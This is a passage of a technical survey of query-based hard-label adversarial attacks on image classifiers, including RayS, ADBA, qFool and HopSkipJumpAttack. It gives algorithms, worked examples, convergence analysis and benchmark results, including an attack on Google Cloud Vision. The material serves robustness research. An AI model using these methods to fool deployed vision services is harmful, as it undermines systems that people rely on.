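| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum helped on the Swin Transformer but not on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. The subspace made a larger difference than momentum on both networks. Without surrogates, ARS-OPT-S did worse than QEBA at both budgets on Inception-v4 and clearly better on Swin. Surrogates gave the smallest perturbations, but adding momentum to them helped little on Inception-v4, where Prior-OPT, an earlier ray-search attack with the same two surrogates and no momentum, reached a perturbation of 3.12 after 10,000 queries.

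### RayS: searching over signs

An attacker who limits the l∞ norm has far fewer directions worth trying. When the margin is nearly linear, it helps to change every pixel value by the full limit r, so the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value. Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu's RayS (2020) searches over these sign vectors without estimating a gradient. It applies only to untargeted l∞ attacks.

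RayS starts with a direction that increases every pixel value and uses binary search to find the boundary along it. It then splits the direction's list of signs into two halves, flips each half in turn, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. It repeats this with quarters, eighths, and so on. Starting with large blocks makes sense because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients.

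Consider an image with four pixel values and the margin

S = −0.24 + 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 2δ₃ + δ₄,

where δᵢ is the change to value i. Increasing all four by r raises the margin by 4r, so the boundary is at r = 0.06. Flipping the first half lowers the margin, so the attacker rejects it. Flipping the second half raises the margin by 6r and brings the boundary to 0.04. Among the single flips that follow, only reversing the fourth value helps, and it brings the boundary to 0.03. The final signs (+, +, −, +) match the signs of the gradient, which is the direction the white-box FGSM attack uses. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* proves a more general version of this result, in which the match depends on how often RayS picks the wrong block.

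### ADBA: comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS needs about ten queries to locate the boundary along a new direction to a precision of 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same distance. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in April 2025.

In the four-pixel example, ADBA tests both half-flips at 0.06. Only the second is adversarial, so the attacker chooses it after two queries. The attacker keeps 0.06 as an upper limit, without learning that the boundary has moved to 0.04. If neither candidate is adversarial, the attacker keeps the current direction. If both are, the attacker tries other distances below the current limit until only one candidate succeeds, and that distance becomes the new limit.

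A variant called ADBA-md chooses these distances so that each candidate has an even chance of succeeding. If the candidates are independent, they give different results half the time, so a comparison takes two rounds of two queries on average, or four queries. In practice, ADBA-md needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

Wang and colleagues tested six ImageNet models on 1,000 images each, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps out of 255) and 10,000 queries. These are the results for ResNet-50.

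| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 97.9% | 769 | 339 |
| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

Across all six models, ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images. RayS did almost as well, so ADBA's contribution is that it needs fewer queries. The query counts for the first three attacks are a poor measure of their efficiency, because those attacks failed on most images. Their low success rates are probably due largely to the norm, since they search all directions, while RayS and ADBA search only those that use the full l∞ allowance. Wang and colleagues cite CGBA but do not compare ADBA with it.

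### DPAttack: a better first direction, 2026

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening the whole image, whatever it shows. DPAttack, described in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), chooses its first direction from the source image without sending a query. The attacker divides the image into small blocks, applies the DCT to each, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. They then draw random noise with the same variances, transform it back to pixels, and keep only the signs. Undefended networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. On ResNet-50, the median l∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along this direction and 0.339 along ADBA's first direction.

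DPAttack also searches over groups of values that have the same sign in its first direction, instead of fixed blocks. Fixed blocks often mix values whose gradients have opposite signs. In the four-pixel example, this is why flipping the second half gained 4r from the third value but lost 2r on the fourth. Grouping by sign leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 groups on an ImageNet image, depending on the block size.

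The advantage is largest when very few queries are allowed. With ResNet-50 and an l∞ limit of 0.05, the version that sets its block size automatically succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA and 16.5% for RayS. At 500 queries the rates were 92.0%, 87.5% and 70.5%, and at 5,000 all three attacks reached 100%. A version with a fixed block size reached 20.5% after only five queries, but the researchers picked that size because it gave the best average success rate, so the comparison favours it.

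Each rate comes from 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little. HopSkipJumpAttack's rate even fell from 20.0% at 300 queries to 16.5% at 400. DPAttack's 32-point lead over ADBA at 50 queries is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead at 500 queries could be. The paper includes CGBA and CGBA-H as baselines only in the l2 tests, not in the l∞ comparison, and reports that DPAttack succeeded more often than both in the l2 tests and with fewer queries.

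## qFool: treating the boundary as a flat surface, 2019

The Boundary Attack tests one small move at a time and discards the results of moves that fail. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) proposed qFool, which uses every label. It submits many small perturbations of a single boundary point, combines the returned labels into an estimate of the boundary's normal vector, and then searches from the source image in that direction.

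qFool relies on the boundary being nearly flat. On a perfectly flat boundary, the normal vector is the same everywhere and gives the direction of the shortest perturbation. An attacker who estimates this vector at any boundary point, even a distant one, therefore knows which direction to move from the source.

### How flat the boundary has to be

Liu and colleagues took this assumption from *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which studied how much random noise it takes to change a label. If the boundary is flat, the noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of pixel values. Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries, but only if the radius of curvature is at least 5d times the length of the shortest perturbation, which is more than 750,000 times for a 224×224 colour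 image. The noise lengths they measured on real networks agreed closely with the √d rule, which is indirect evidence that the boundaries curve very little in most directions.

qFool needs this flatness over a long distance. It reaches the boundary with random noise, so its first boundary point is typically about 388 times as far from the source as the nearest one, and the normal vectors at the two points have to be similar.

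Direct measurements are less favourable to the assumption of a flat boundary. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary curved strongly in only a few directions, which were largely the same from image to image. On LeNet, a small network, they took the 200 most curved of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image. The part of an adversarial perturbation that lay in those directions was 0.64 times as long as the whole, compared with 0.25 for random noise. They also found that the boundary near natural images curved more one way than the other. Paiton and colleagues found the same tendency in normally trained ResNets, so the bends do not average out.

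*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) goes further and concludes that a flat surface could not approximate the boundaries of the network it examines. It plots the network's scores along lines between images, including several cases chosen because they were atypical. These plots are good evidence that the boundary isn't flat over the distance between two images, but they don't establish how flat it is close to one of them.

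### Turning labels into a normal vector

An untargeted attack with qFool runs as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the source until the label changes, then use binary search along the noise to find a boundary point P.
2. Draw n small random vectors η₁, …, ηₙ of equal length and query each P + ηᵢ. Set zᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. Add up the vectors with these signs and rescale the sum to length 1: ξ = Σ zᵢηᵢ / ‖Σ zᵢηᵢ‖.
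4. Use binary search from the source along ξ to find a new boundary point.

To see why the sum in step 3 points along the normal vector, split each sample into two parts, ηᵢ = aᵢw + tᵢ. Here w is the unit normal vector pointing to the adversarial side, and tᵢ lies along the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the label depends only on aᵢ, so zᵢ is the sign of aᵢ and

zᵢηᵢ = |aᵢ|w + zᵢtᵢ.

The first part always points in the direction of w, whichever label the classifier returns. The second part is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions along the boundary. As n grows, the sum of the normal parts grows in proportion to n, while the parts along the boundary largely cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √n.

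Suppose the attacker tries three directions in the plane of the flat-boundary example: (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, −0.28), all scaled down to a small length. The first and third cross to the adversarial side, so the attacker keeps them unchanged. The second produces the correct label, so the attacker reverses it to (0.8, −0.6). The sum is (2.36, −0.08), and its alignment with the true normal vector, (1, 0), is more than 0.999.

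A real image has 150,527 directions along the boundary instead of one, so the samples' components in those directions take far more samples to cancel out. Sign-OPT adds up its samples in the same way. On a flat boundary, the accuracy formula for its estimate gives an alignment of about 0.02 with 100 queries and 0.2 with 10,000.

### Searching along an imperfect estimate

In the flat-boundary example, a search along an estimate with alignment k ends at distance 1/k. This distance is 1 for a perfect estimate, but 3.33 for an alignment of 0.3, which is farther than the current distance of 2. If k is negative, the search never reaches the boundary.

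An estimate can thus be very useful at the start of an attack and harmful later. From a noisy starting point at distance 388, an estimate based on 100 queries brings the attacker to about 49, but from distance 2, an estimate based on 10,000 queries would take it out to about 5. The published algorithm accepts the new boundary point without checking that it is closer to the source than the old one.

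Curvature causes a separate problem, which Reza and colleagues raised in 2023. A search along the normal vector can miss a narrow adversarial region. Suppose the adversarial region is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), with the source still at the origin. Binary search could produce the boundary point (1.2, 0.6), where the normal vector is (0.8, −0.6). A line from the source in that direction passes 1.2 from the disc's centre, so it misses the disc even though the attacker knows the normal vector exactly.

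### Dividing the queries and setting the noise size

The boundary isn't perfectly flat, so Liu and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 4 from each new boundary point. Each new point should be closer to the best boundary point and have a normal vector more similar to the one there. If the boundary were perfectly flat, the attacker could use the whole query budget on one estimate at the first boundary point.

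In qFool, the attacker chooses greedily how many queries to use at each boundary point. The attacker starts with a small batch, estimates the normal vector and searches along it. They then add another batch at the same point and repeat the estimate with all the samples collected there. When an extra batch no longer shortens the perturbation by enough, the attacker moves to the new boundary point and starts again.

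With a budget of 10,000 queries, none of the 250 test images needed more than four rounds, and over 30% needed only two. The last round used most of the queries. This fits the 1/k rule, since a rough estimate is enough to move closer from a distant starting point, but the final distance depends on an accurate one. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later replaced this trial-and-error allocation with a calculated one in *GeoDA* (2020).

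Having few rounds also saves time, because the queries within a batch do not depend on each other and the attacker can send them all at once. At 10,000 queries, qFool took about three rounds, compared with about 500 consecutive steps for the Boundary Attack.

The samples in step 2 have to be short enough for the boundary to look flat but long enough to cross it. Binary search leaves the boundary point slightly on the adversarial side, and Rahmati and colleagues observed that very small noise therefore never brings back the correct label. Very large noise also makes every sample adversarial, because it spoils the image. Liu and colleagues aim for an even split between the two labels. They adjust the noise length ω after each round k by

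ω₍ₖ₊₁₎ = ωₖ(1 + φₖρₖ), with φₖ = −sign(ρₖ)φ₍ₖ₋₁₎,

where ρ is 0.5 minus the share of adversarial samples and φ starts at −1. If 70% of the first samples are adversarial, ρ is −0.2 and the noise grows by 20%. As long as more than half the samples stay adversarial, φ keeps its value and the noise continues to grow. That corrects noise that starts too small, but noise that starts too large only gets larger.

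### Sampling from low frequencies

In a second version of qFool, the attacker draws the samples only from the 75×75 lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, about a ninth of those in a 224×224 image. Liu and colleagues chose this size after testing the attack on 250 ImageNet training images, where the best sizes ranged from 70×70 to 90×90.

The qFool paper attributes the benefit of searching only low frequencies to the smaller number of directions that have to cancel, but this cannot be the whole explanation. By the 2016 analysis, confining the perturbation to a random subspace with a ninth of the dimensions makes the shortest adversarial perturbation about three times as long, which offsets the gain from a more accurate estimate of the normal vector. Low frequencies therefore help only if they contain more of the normal vector than a random subspace of the same dimension would.

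### Results against the Boundary Attack

Liu and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, allowing the hard-label attacks about 10,000 queries each. The figures are median MSEs.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.15 × 10⁻³ | 1.79 × 10⁻³ |
| qFool, all frequencies | 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| qFool, low frequencies | 6.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ |
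| DeepFool (white-box) | 2.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

On ResNet-50, these figures correspond to l2 sizes of about 13.2 for the Boundary Attack, 3.9 for qFool and 2.5 for its low-frequency version. Restricting qFool to low frequencies reduced the typical l2 size by 37% on ResNet-50, 27% on VGG-19 and 15% on Inception-v3.

Comparing qFool with DeepFool gives a rough check on the flat-boundary assumption. If the boundary were flat, an estimate from 10,000 queries would give qFool a perturbation about five times the shortest possible length on a 224×224 image. With all frequencies, qFool's perturbations were 6.5 times as long as DeepFool's on VGG-19, which is close to that figure, but about 25 times as long on ResNet-50. The queries qFool uses in earlier rounds are too few to explain such a difference, so curvature is a likely cause.

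Rahmati and colleagues ran both attacks again on ResNet-50 with 350 images. qFool reached median l2 perturbation sizes of 16.05, 7.52 and 1.12 after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, compared with 47.92, 24.67 and 5.13 for the Boundary Attack. The 2019 results at 10,000 queries fall between these values. The retest is not fully independent, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard worked on both papers.

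These medians do not show how often qFool fails. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that the qFool paper reports no overall success rate, so readers cannot tell from it how many images ended with a perturbation too large to be useful.

### The Google Cloud Vision test

Liu and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns several tags for an image, each with a confidence score. They used only the top tag. After 1,500 queries, they had altered a photograph tagged "dog like mammal" so that the service tagged it "hair", with an MSE of 7.53 × 10⁻⁵, or a typical change of about two brightness steps out of 255. The tag of another picture changed from "flag" to "sky" after 500 queries, with an MSE of 2.66 × 10⁻⁶, or less than half a brightness step.

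These query counts are very low, but they come from two published examples with no reported success rate. The new tags may also have been easy to reach, because a photograph of a dog contains hair and one of a flag may well contain sky. The attack may only have had to change the order of two reasonable tags. Brunner and colleagues attacked the same service with their biased random walk in a paper at the same conference.

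### The targeted version

As in the Boundary Attack, the targeted attacker starts from an image of the target class, then uses binary search to reach the boundary. The resulting boundary point is usually far from the source, and Liu and colleagues accept that the boundary cannot count as flat over that distance. Instead of searching from the source along the estimated normal vector, the attacker takes a short step from the boundary point P:

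Q = P + δξ.

Q lies just inside the target region. The attacker then searches the line between Q and the source for a new boundary point, and repeats the process until the line to the source is parallel to the estimated normal vector.

This step is much less sensitive to a poor estimate. In the flat-boundary example, suppose δ = 0.2 and the attack starts from (1, √3), at distance 2. With a perfect estimate, the next boundary point is at distance 1.76. With an alignment of 0.3 and the error pointing in a new direction, it is at about 1.92, whereas the untargeted search would end at 3.33. However, each estimate brings only a small gain. If δ and the alignment stay the same, the errors along the boundary also eventually cancel the progress, and the attack settles at a distance of about 1.14 instead of the minimum of 1.

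Liu and colleagues tested the targeted attack on 250 ImageNet images, with a random target class and target image for each. qFool found much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack in the first several thousand queries, but the Boundary Attack overtook it at around 100,000 queries. This early advantage matters more to an attacker with a limited query budget. Using low frequencies helped here too. In one example, where the attack changed VGG-19's label for a cardoon to "vase" with 50,000 queries, it reduced the MSE from 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.12 × 10⁻⁴, which roughly halved the length of the perturbation.

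Starting from a target image closer to the source did not reliably give a smaller perturbation. Liu and colleagues attacked one photograph of a school bus from nine target images, using about 100,000 queries each time. The nearest target image started at an MSE of 0.122 and the farthest at 0.211, yet these two attacks ended with perturbations of almost the same size, 3.09 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.08 × 10⁻⁴, the smallest of the nine.

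## HopSkipJumpAttack: estimating the gradient of the margin from labels, 2019

Chen and colleagues released HopSkipJumpAttack in April 2019, a month after qFool appeared, and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. As in qFool, the attacker estimates the normal vector with a signed sum of random samples. Chen and colleagues describe this sum as an estimate of the margin's gradient.

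HopSkipJumpAttack and qFool differ mainly in how they use the gradient estimate in untargeted attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack takes a step along the estimate from the boundary point and then searches back towards the source, while qFool searches along the estimate from the source. qFool uses a step similar to HopSkipJumpAttack's only for targeted attacks.

### One round of the attack

The attack starts from any adversarial image. Round t has three steps.

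1. **Search.** Use binary search between the source x and the latest adversarial image to find a boundary point xₜ.
2. **Estimate.** Draw 100√t random vectors u of length 1, query each xₜ + δu, and combine the labels into an estimated normal vector v, also of length 1.
3. **Step.** Set the step length to ξ = ‖xₜ − x‖/√t and query xₜ + ξv. If this image is not adversarial, halve ξ and try again until it is.

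The image from step 3 is often farther from the source than xₜ. The attack gets closer to the source in the next search, because the line back to the source now meets the boundary at a better angle.

In the flat-boundary example, the current boundary point is (1, √3), at distance 2 from the source. With a perfect estimate, the first step has length 2 and leads to (3, √3), at distance 3.46. The line from there to the source crosses the boundary at (1, 0.58), at distance 1.155. Two more rounds reduce the distance to 1.049 and then 1.019. qFool would reach the optimum of 1 in a single search, so HopSkipJumpAttack is slower when the estimate is perfect. With an alignment of 0.3, and the error perpendicular to the current direction, the step leads to a boundary point at distance 1.90, slightly closer than the original 2, while the qFool search would end at 3.33.

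On a flat boundary, any step along a positively aligned estimate stays adversarial, so the attacker never has to halve it. The attacker needs to halve the step when the boundary curves and a long step passes all the way through an adversarial region. The boundary point is slightly inside the region, so a short enough step always stays adversarial.

### Convergence with an exact gradient

Theorem 1 in the paper covers an idealised attacker who knows the gradient exactly and faces a classifier with two classes. It measures progress by r, the cosine of the angle between the line from the source to xₜ and the gradient at xₜ. Chen and colleagues call a boundary point stationary if r = 1, meaning that the line meets the boundary at a right angle. The theorem states that with steps of length ‖xₜ − x‖/t^q, for some q between ½ and 1,

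1 − r ≤ c·t^(q−1),

where c is a constant. For q just above ½, the bound falls roughly as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The margin's gradient also has to change smoothly and must not vanish on the boundary.

A stationary point need not be the closest boundary point. Suppose the flat-boundary example had a second adversarial region on the opposite side of the source, behind a flat boundary at distance 5. An attack that started in that region would converge to a point at distance 5. Chen and colleagues suspect that something similar limits their targeted attacks, which start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

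The published attack uses q = ½, just outside the range the theorem permits, so the theorem would not cover it even if the gradient were exact. The proof requires the squares of the relative step lengths to have a finite sum, but with q = ½ they are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum is infinite. The proof also assumes that the terms of any series with a finite sum shrink faster than 1/t, which is true if the terms steadily decrease but not in general. The stated rate is therefore less secure than the general conclusion that the attack approaches stationary points.

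On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared q = ½ with steps that shrink faster, steps that stay proportional to the distance, fixed steps, and a search over many step lengths in each round. The 1/√t rule, which corresponds to q = ½, did best. Searching over step lengths used extra queries early on but later converged at a similar rate, and fixed steps did worse.

### Bias and the sampling radius

The sampling radius δ has to be small because the boundary is curved. Theorem 2 bounds the resulting bias, meaning the error that would remain if the attacker could average over endless samples:

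cos(angle between average estimate and ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²).

Here d is the number of pixel values and L limits how fast the gradient ∇S can change between points. As δ shrinks to zero, the cosine goes to 1 and the bias disappears.

The proof sorts the sampled directions by how far they point to either side of the boundary. A sample that points clearly to one side gets the same label as it would if the boundary were flat. Curvature can change the label only in a narrow band of directions nearly parallel to the boundary, and the width of this band is proportional to δ. In high dimensions nearly all random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary, so even a narrow band can contain many of them, and δ has to shrink as d grows.

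Chen and colleagues set δ to D/d, where D is the distance between the source and the latest adversarial image. With R = ‖∇S‖/L, the bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(D/R)², which no longer depends on the number of pixels. The boundary's radius of curvature at the boundary point is at least R. If R is ten times D, the cosine is at least 0.989. If R is smaller than about 1.06 times D, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a positive cosine, so the theorem is most useful late in an attack, when D is small.

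For an ImageNet image at D = 10, this radius changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00004 of a brightness step. A service that accepts only whole steps would round nearly all of that away. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, had this problem when they attacked online services. They rounded each query themselves and used the rounded perturbation in the sum, which can help only if the samples are large enough that rounding doesn't erase them.

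A larger sampling radius may do little harm. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJumpAttack to classifiers that return partly random labels, which requires a larger radius. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with fixed labels, increasing the radius by several orders of magnitude did not noticeably change the final perturbation size. The boundaries of those networks must be flatter, at the scale of the samples, than the worst case the theorem covers.

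### Why the binary search is so precise

The sampling radius determines the search tolerance of d^(−3/2), which requires 26 queries per search on a 224×224 colour image. A random sample of length D/d typically moves only 1/√d of that length along the normal vector, or D·d^(−3/2), which equals the largest error the search can leave. If the search were much coarser, every sample would be adversarial.

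Even at this precision, the samples rarely divide evenly. In the worst case, the boundary point lies one standard deviation of the samples' normal component inside the adversarial region, and 84% of the samples are adversarial. The plain sum then contains a large multiple of the average sample, which is random and has nothing to do with the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack removes it by subtracting the mean label φ̄ from every label:

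ĝ = Σ (φ_b − φ̄)u_b / (B − 1), summed over the B samples.

By Theorem 3, this reduces the estimate's variance (its random scatter around the average) when the mean label differs from zero by more than about 1/√B. For 100 samples the threshold is 0.1, or a split of 55 to 45. The printed theorem uses labels of −1 and +1 but its proof uses 0 and 1, so its formula for the size of the reduction is unreliable. A direct calculation with labels of ±1 confirms the threshold and shows that the variance changes by a factor of about (1 − m²)B/(B − 1), where m is the mean label. At a split of 70 to 30, m is 0.4 and the variance falls by about 15%.

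In the worst case, where 84% of the labels agree, the plain sum is 39% less aligned with the gradient than it would be with an even split. Subtracting the mean label limits the loss to about 17%. If all the labels agree, the subtraction makes every weight zero and the attacker gets no estimate.

Chen and colleagues tested their choice of radius and the subtraction of the mean label on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, where they could compare the estimates with the true gradient. They tried radii from a hundredth to a hundred times their own, and their own gave the highest alignment on average. Subtracting the mean label also improved the alignment, mostly at badly chosen radii.

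### How accurate one batch is

An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate when it comes from few samples. We can calculate the alignment when the boundary is flat and the boundary point lies exactly on it. We draw N samples whose d components are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scaling all the samples by the same factor doesn't affect the result.

- Along the normal vector, each signed sample contributes √(2/π), or about 0.80, on average, which adds up to about N√(2/π).
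- In each of the other d − 1 directions, the samples largely cancel and leave a random number of typical size √N, so together these directions contribute a length of about √(Nd).

The alignment is the normal part divided by the length of the whole sum:

alignment = √(q/(1 + q)), where q = 2N/(πd).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this formula in a more general form that also covers random labels, and found that it agreed with simulations.

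For 100 samples and d = 150,528, q is 0.00042 and the alignment is about 0.02. Li and colleagues get the same figure from a slightly different formula for mutually perpendicular samples. At this alignment, the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true normal vector, at an angle of 88.8°. When q is small, doubling the alignment takes four times as many samples. An alignment of 0.3 would take about 23,400 queries at a single boundary point, nearly all of the 25,000 that Chen and colleagues allowed per image.

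The same 100 samples give a much better alignment on smaller images, 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.27 on MNIST. This fits the experiments, in which the attack levelled off soonest on MNIST and was still improving on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspected that both the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary affect how many queries the attack needs.

Researchers have since used alignment to compare other estimators. For example, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives the expected alignment for Sign-OPT and related attacks.

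### How many rounds a budget buys

The batch size grows with the square root of the round number, so the first five batches contain 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224 samples. These total 838 queries, and a sixth batch of 245 would exceed a budget of 1,000. Each round also needs 26 queries for the search and at least one to test the step, and the attack ends with one more search. Five full rounds therefore take at least 999 queries, not counting those used to find a starting image.

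The table gives the same count for the other budgets that Chen and colleagues report. The counts are for a 224×224 colour image with no steps halved, and the alignments are for a flat boundary.

| Query budget | Rounds, counting samples only | Rounds, with searches and step tests | Samples in the last full round | Alignment in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 224 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 16 | 400 | 0.04 |
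| 20,000 | 44 | 42 | 648 | 0.05 |

At the largest budget, about 94% of the queries go into estimating the gradient. This way of counting can be checked against MNIST, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured a median of 12,844 queries per run. If they used 32 rounds, as they did in other tests in the paper, a run should take about 12,330 samples and a little over 500 queries for searches and step tests, which is very close to the measured median.

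Such weak estimates are still useful far from the source. In the flat-boundary example, random noise typically first meets the boundary at distance 388. If the attack starts there and the error in each estimate is perpendicular to the current direction, the first round reduces the distance to 61, and the next four reduce it to 36, 27, 22 and 18.

Close to the source, steps based on the same estimates can increase the distance. From distance 2, a first-round step of length 2 with an alignment of 0.02 leads to a boundary point at distance 2.73. The published algorithm checks that the step ends at an adversarial image, but not that the next boundary point is closer than the last. The steps shorten and the batches grow from round to round, so the steps eventually start to help. At distance 2, on the standard schedule, this happens in round 41, near the end of a 20,000-query budget.

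Larger batches from the start would not necessarily help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied every batch size by factors of up to five. Each round then made more progress, but the perturbation size after a given number of queries stayed about the same. Using queries for better estimates seems to work about as well as using them for more rounds, at least on the small images they tested.

### Results against the Boundary Attack and OPT

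Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with the Boundary Attack and OPT on four image collections. The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50 and 100 correctly classified photographs, ten from each of ten randomly chosen classes. The tests on the three smaller collections used 1,000 images each. Every untargeted attack started by blending the source image with random noise until the label changed. For targeted attacks, they chose a random target class and gave all the attacks the same random image from that class as a starting point. They ran the Boundary Attack and OPT from public code with the recommended settings.

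These are the median l2 perturbation sizes on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| Untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
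| Targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJumpAttack reached a smaller perturbation in 5,000 untargeted queries than either of the others did in 20,000. Its final perturbation, of size 0.84, corresponds to a typical change of about half a brightness step per pixel value. The exact medians are uncertain because they come from only 100 images in ten classes, but gaps of three to fourteen times are too large to be due to sampling chance. Chen and colleagues did not include qFool, the attack most similar to theirs, in the comparison.

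In targeted attacks, the median perturbation was still 10.95, or about seven brightness steps, after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues conclude that an imperceptible targeted perturbation on ImageNet still takes tens of thousands of queries.

HopSkipJumpAttack's advantage was smallest on MNIST. After 20,000 queries in the untargeted setting, its median perturbation was 1.48, compared with 1.50 for the Boundary Attack. In a later MNIST test by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the Boundary Attack reached a smaller median perturbation, 0.46 compared with 0.61, but used 27,560 queries, more than twice as many as HopSkipJumpAttack. So on small images, the Boundary Attack's random walk can match HopSkipJumpAttack if it has enough queries.

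Chen and colleagues also compare their results with the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, which reached an average l2 size of 0.96 in targeted attacks on ImageNet. They note that HopSkipJumpAttack comes close to this with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but that is for untargeted attacks, which are much easier. In targeted attacks, its median after 20,000 queries was eleven times the Carlini-Wagner average. The comparison is more favourable on CIFAR-10, where Carlini-Wagner averaged 0.33 and targeted HopSkipJumpAttack had a median of 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000 on a ResNet. Averages and medians are not directly comparable.

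### The l∞ version

To minimise the largest change to any pixel value, the attacker changes the step and the search. The step uses only the signs of the gradient estimate, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. The binary search finds the smallest distance c for which the image stays adversarial when each pixel value is clipped to within c of its value in the source. This search needs a finer tolerance, d^(−2), and takes 35 queries on an ImageNet image.

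With 1,000 untargeted queries on CIFAR-10, this version kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the source for around 70% of images. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that, but this test puts it at a disadvantage because it minimises the l2 norm. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack's median l∞ perturbation was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 12.7% success rate that Wang and colleagues later reported for a limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, unless they ran the l2 version.

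An estimate with an alignment of 0.02 matches the gradient's sign for only about 50.7% of pixel values, if the components of the two behave like correlated normal random numbers. The attack still makes progress because this small majority adds up over 150,528 values.

### Later use as a baseline

Later attacks built on HopSkipJumpAttack, and it became a standard baseline. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes QEBA as building on it. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses it as a baseline with 100 samples per gradient estimate and a budget of 500 queries in most tests. On the original schedule, the first three batches would use 414 of those queries, so the attack can run for only two or three rounds.

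Newer attacks succeed much more often than HopSkipJumpAttack when limited to 1,000 queries or fewer. In l2 tests on a ResNet-50, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 8.0% of images within 500 queries and 9.5% within 1,000. SurFree, which doesn't estimate a gradient, succeeded on 18.0% and 26.0%, and the better of two DPAttack versions succeeded on 34.5% and 44.5%.

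## GeoDA and QEBA: getting more from each gradient query, 2020

On an ImageNet photograph, 100 queries give an estimate of the normal vector that is almost perpendicular to the true one. In 2020, two groups presented attacks that make better use of the same number of queries at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. GeoDA, by Rahmati and colleagues, keeps qFool's search from the source image and calculates how many queries each round should receive. QEBA, by Li and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's loop but draws its samples from a small set of directions that probably contains much of the normal vector. An optional version of GeoDA restricts its samples in the same way.

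### GeoDA's step for different norms

GeoDA is an untargeted attack. In each round, the attacker estimates the unit normal vector w at the current boundary point x_B with the same signed sum as in qFool. They then treat the boundary as a flat surface through x_B, perpendicular to w, and look for the smallest perturbation v that takes the source x to that surface:

minimise ‖v‖_p subject to wᵀv = wᵀ(x_B − x).

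The l_p norm ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |vᵢ|^p. For p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and as p grows it approaches the l∞ norm. For any p above 1, the solution is

vᵢ ∝ sign(wᵢ)·|wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)).

For p = 2, v points along w. As p grows, the exponent goes to zero and only the signs remain, so every pixel value changes by the same amount. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole change is concentrated in the pixel value with the largest |wᵢ|. The general formula printed in the paper keeps only the signs for every p, which is correct only for the l∞ norm.

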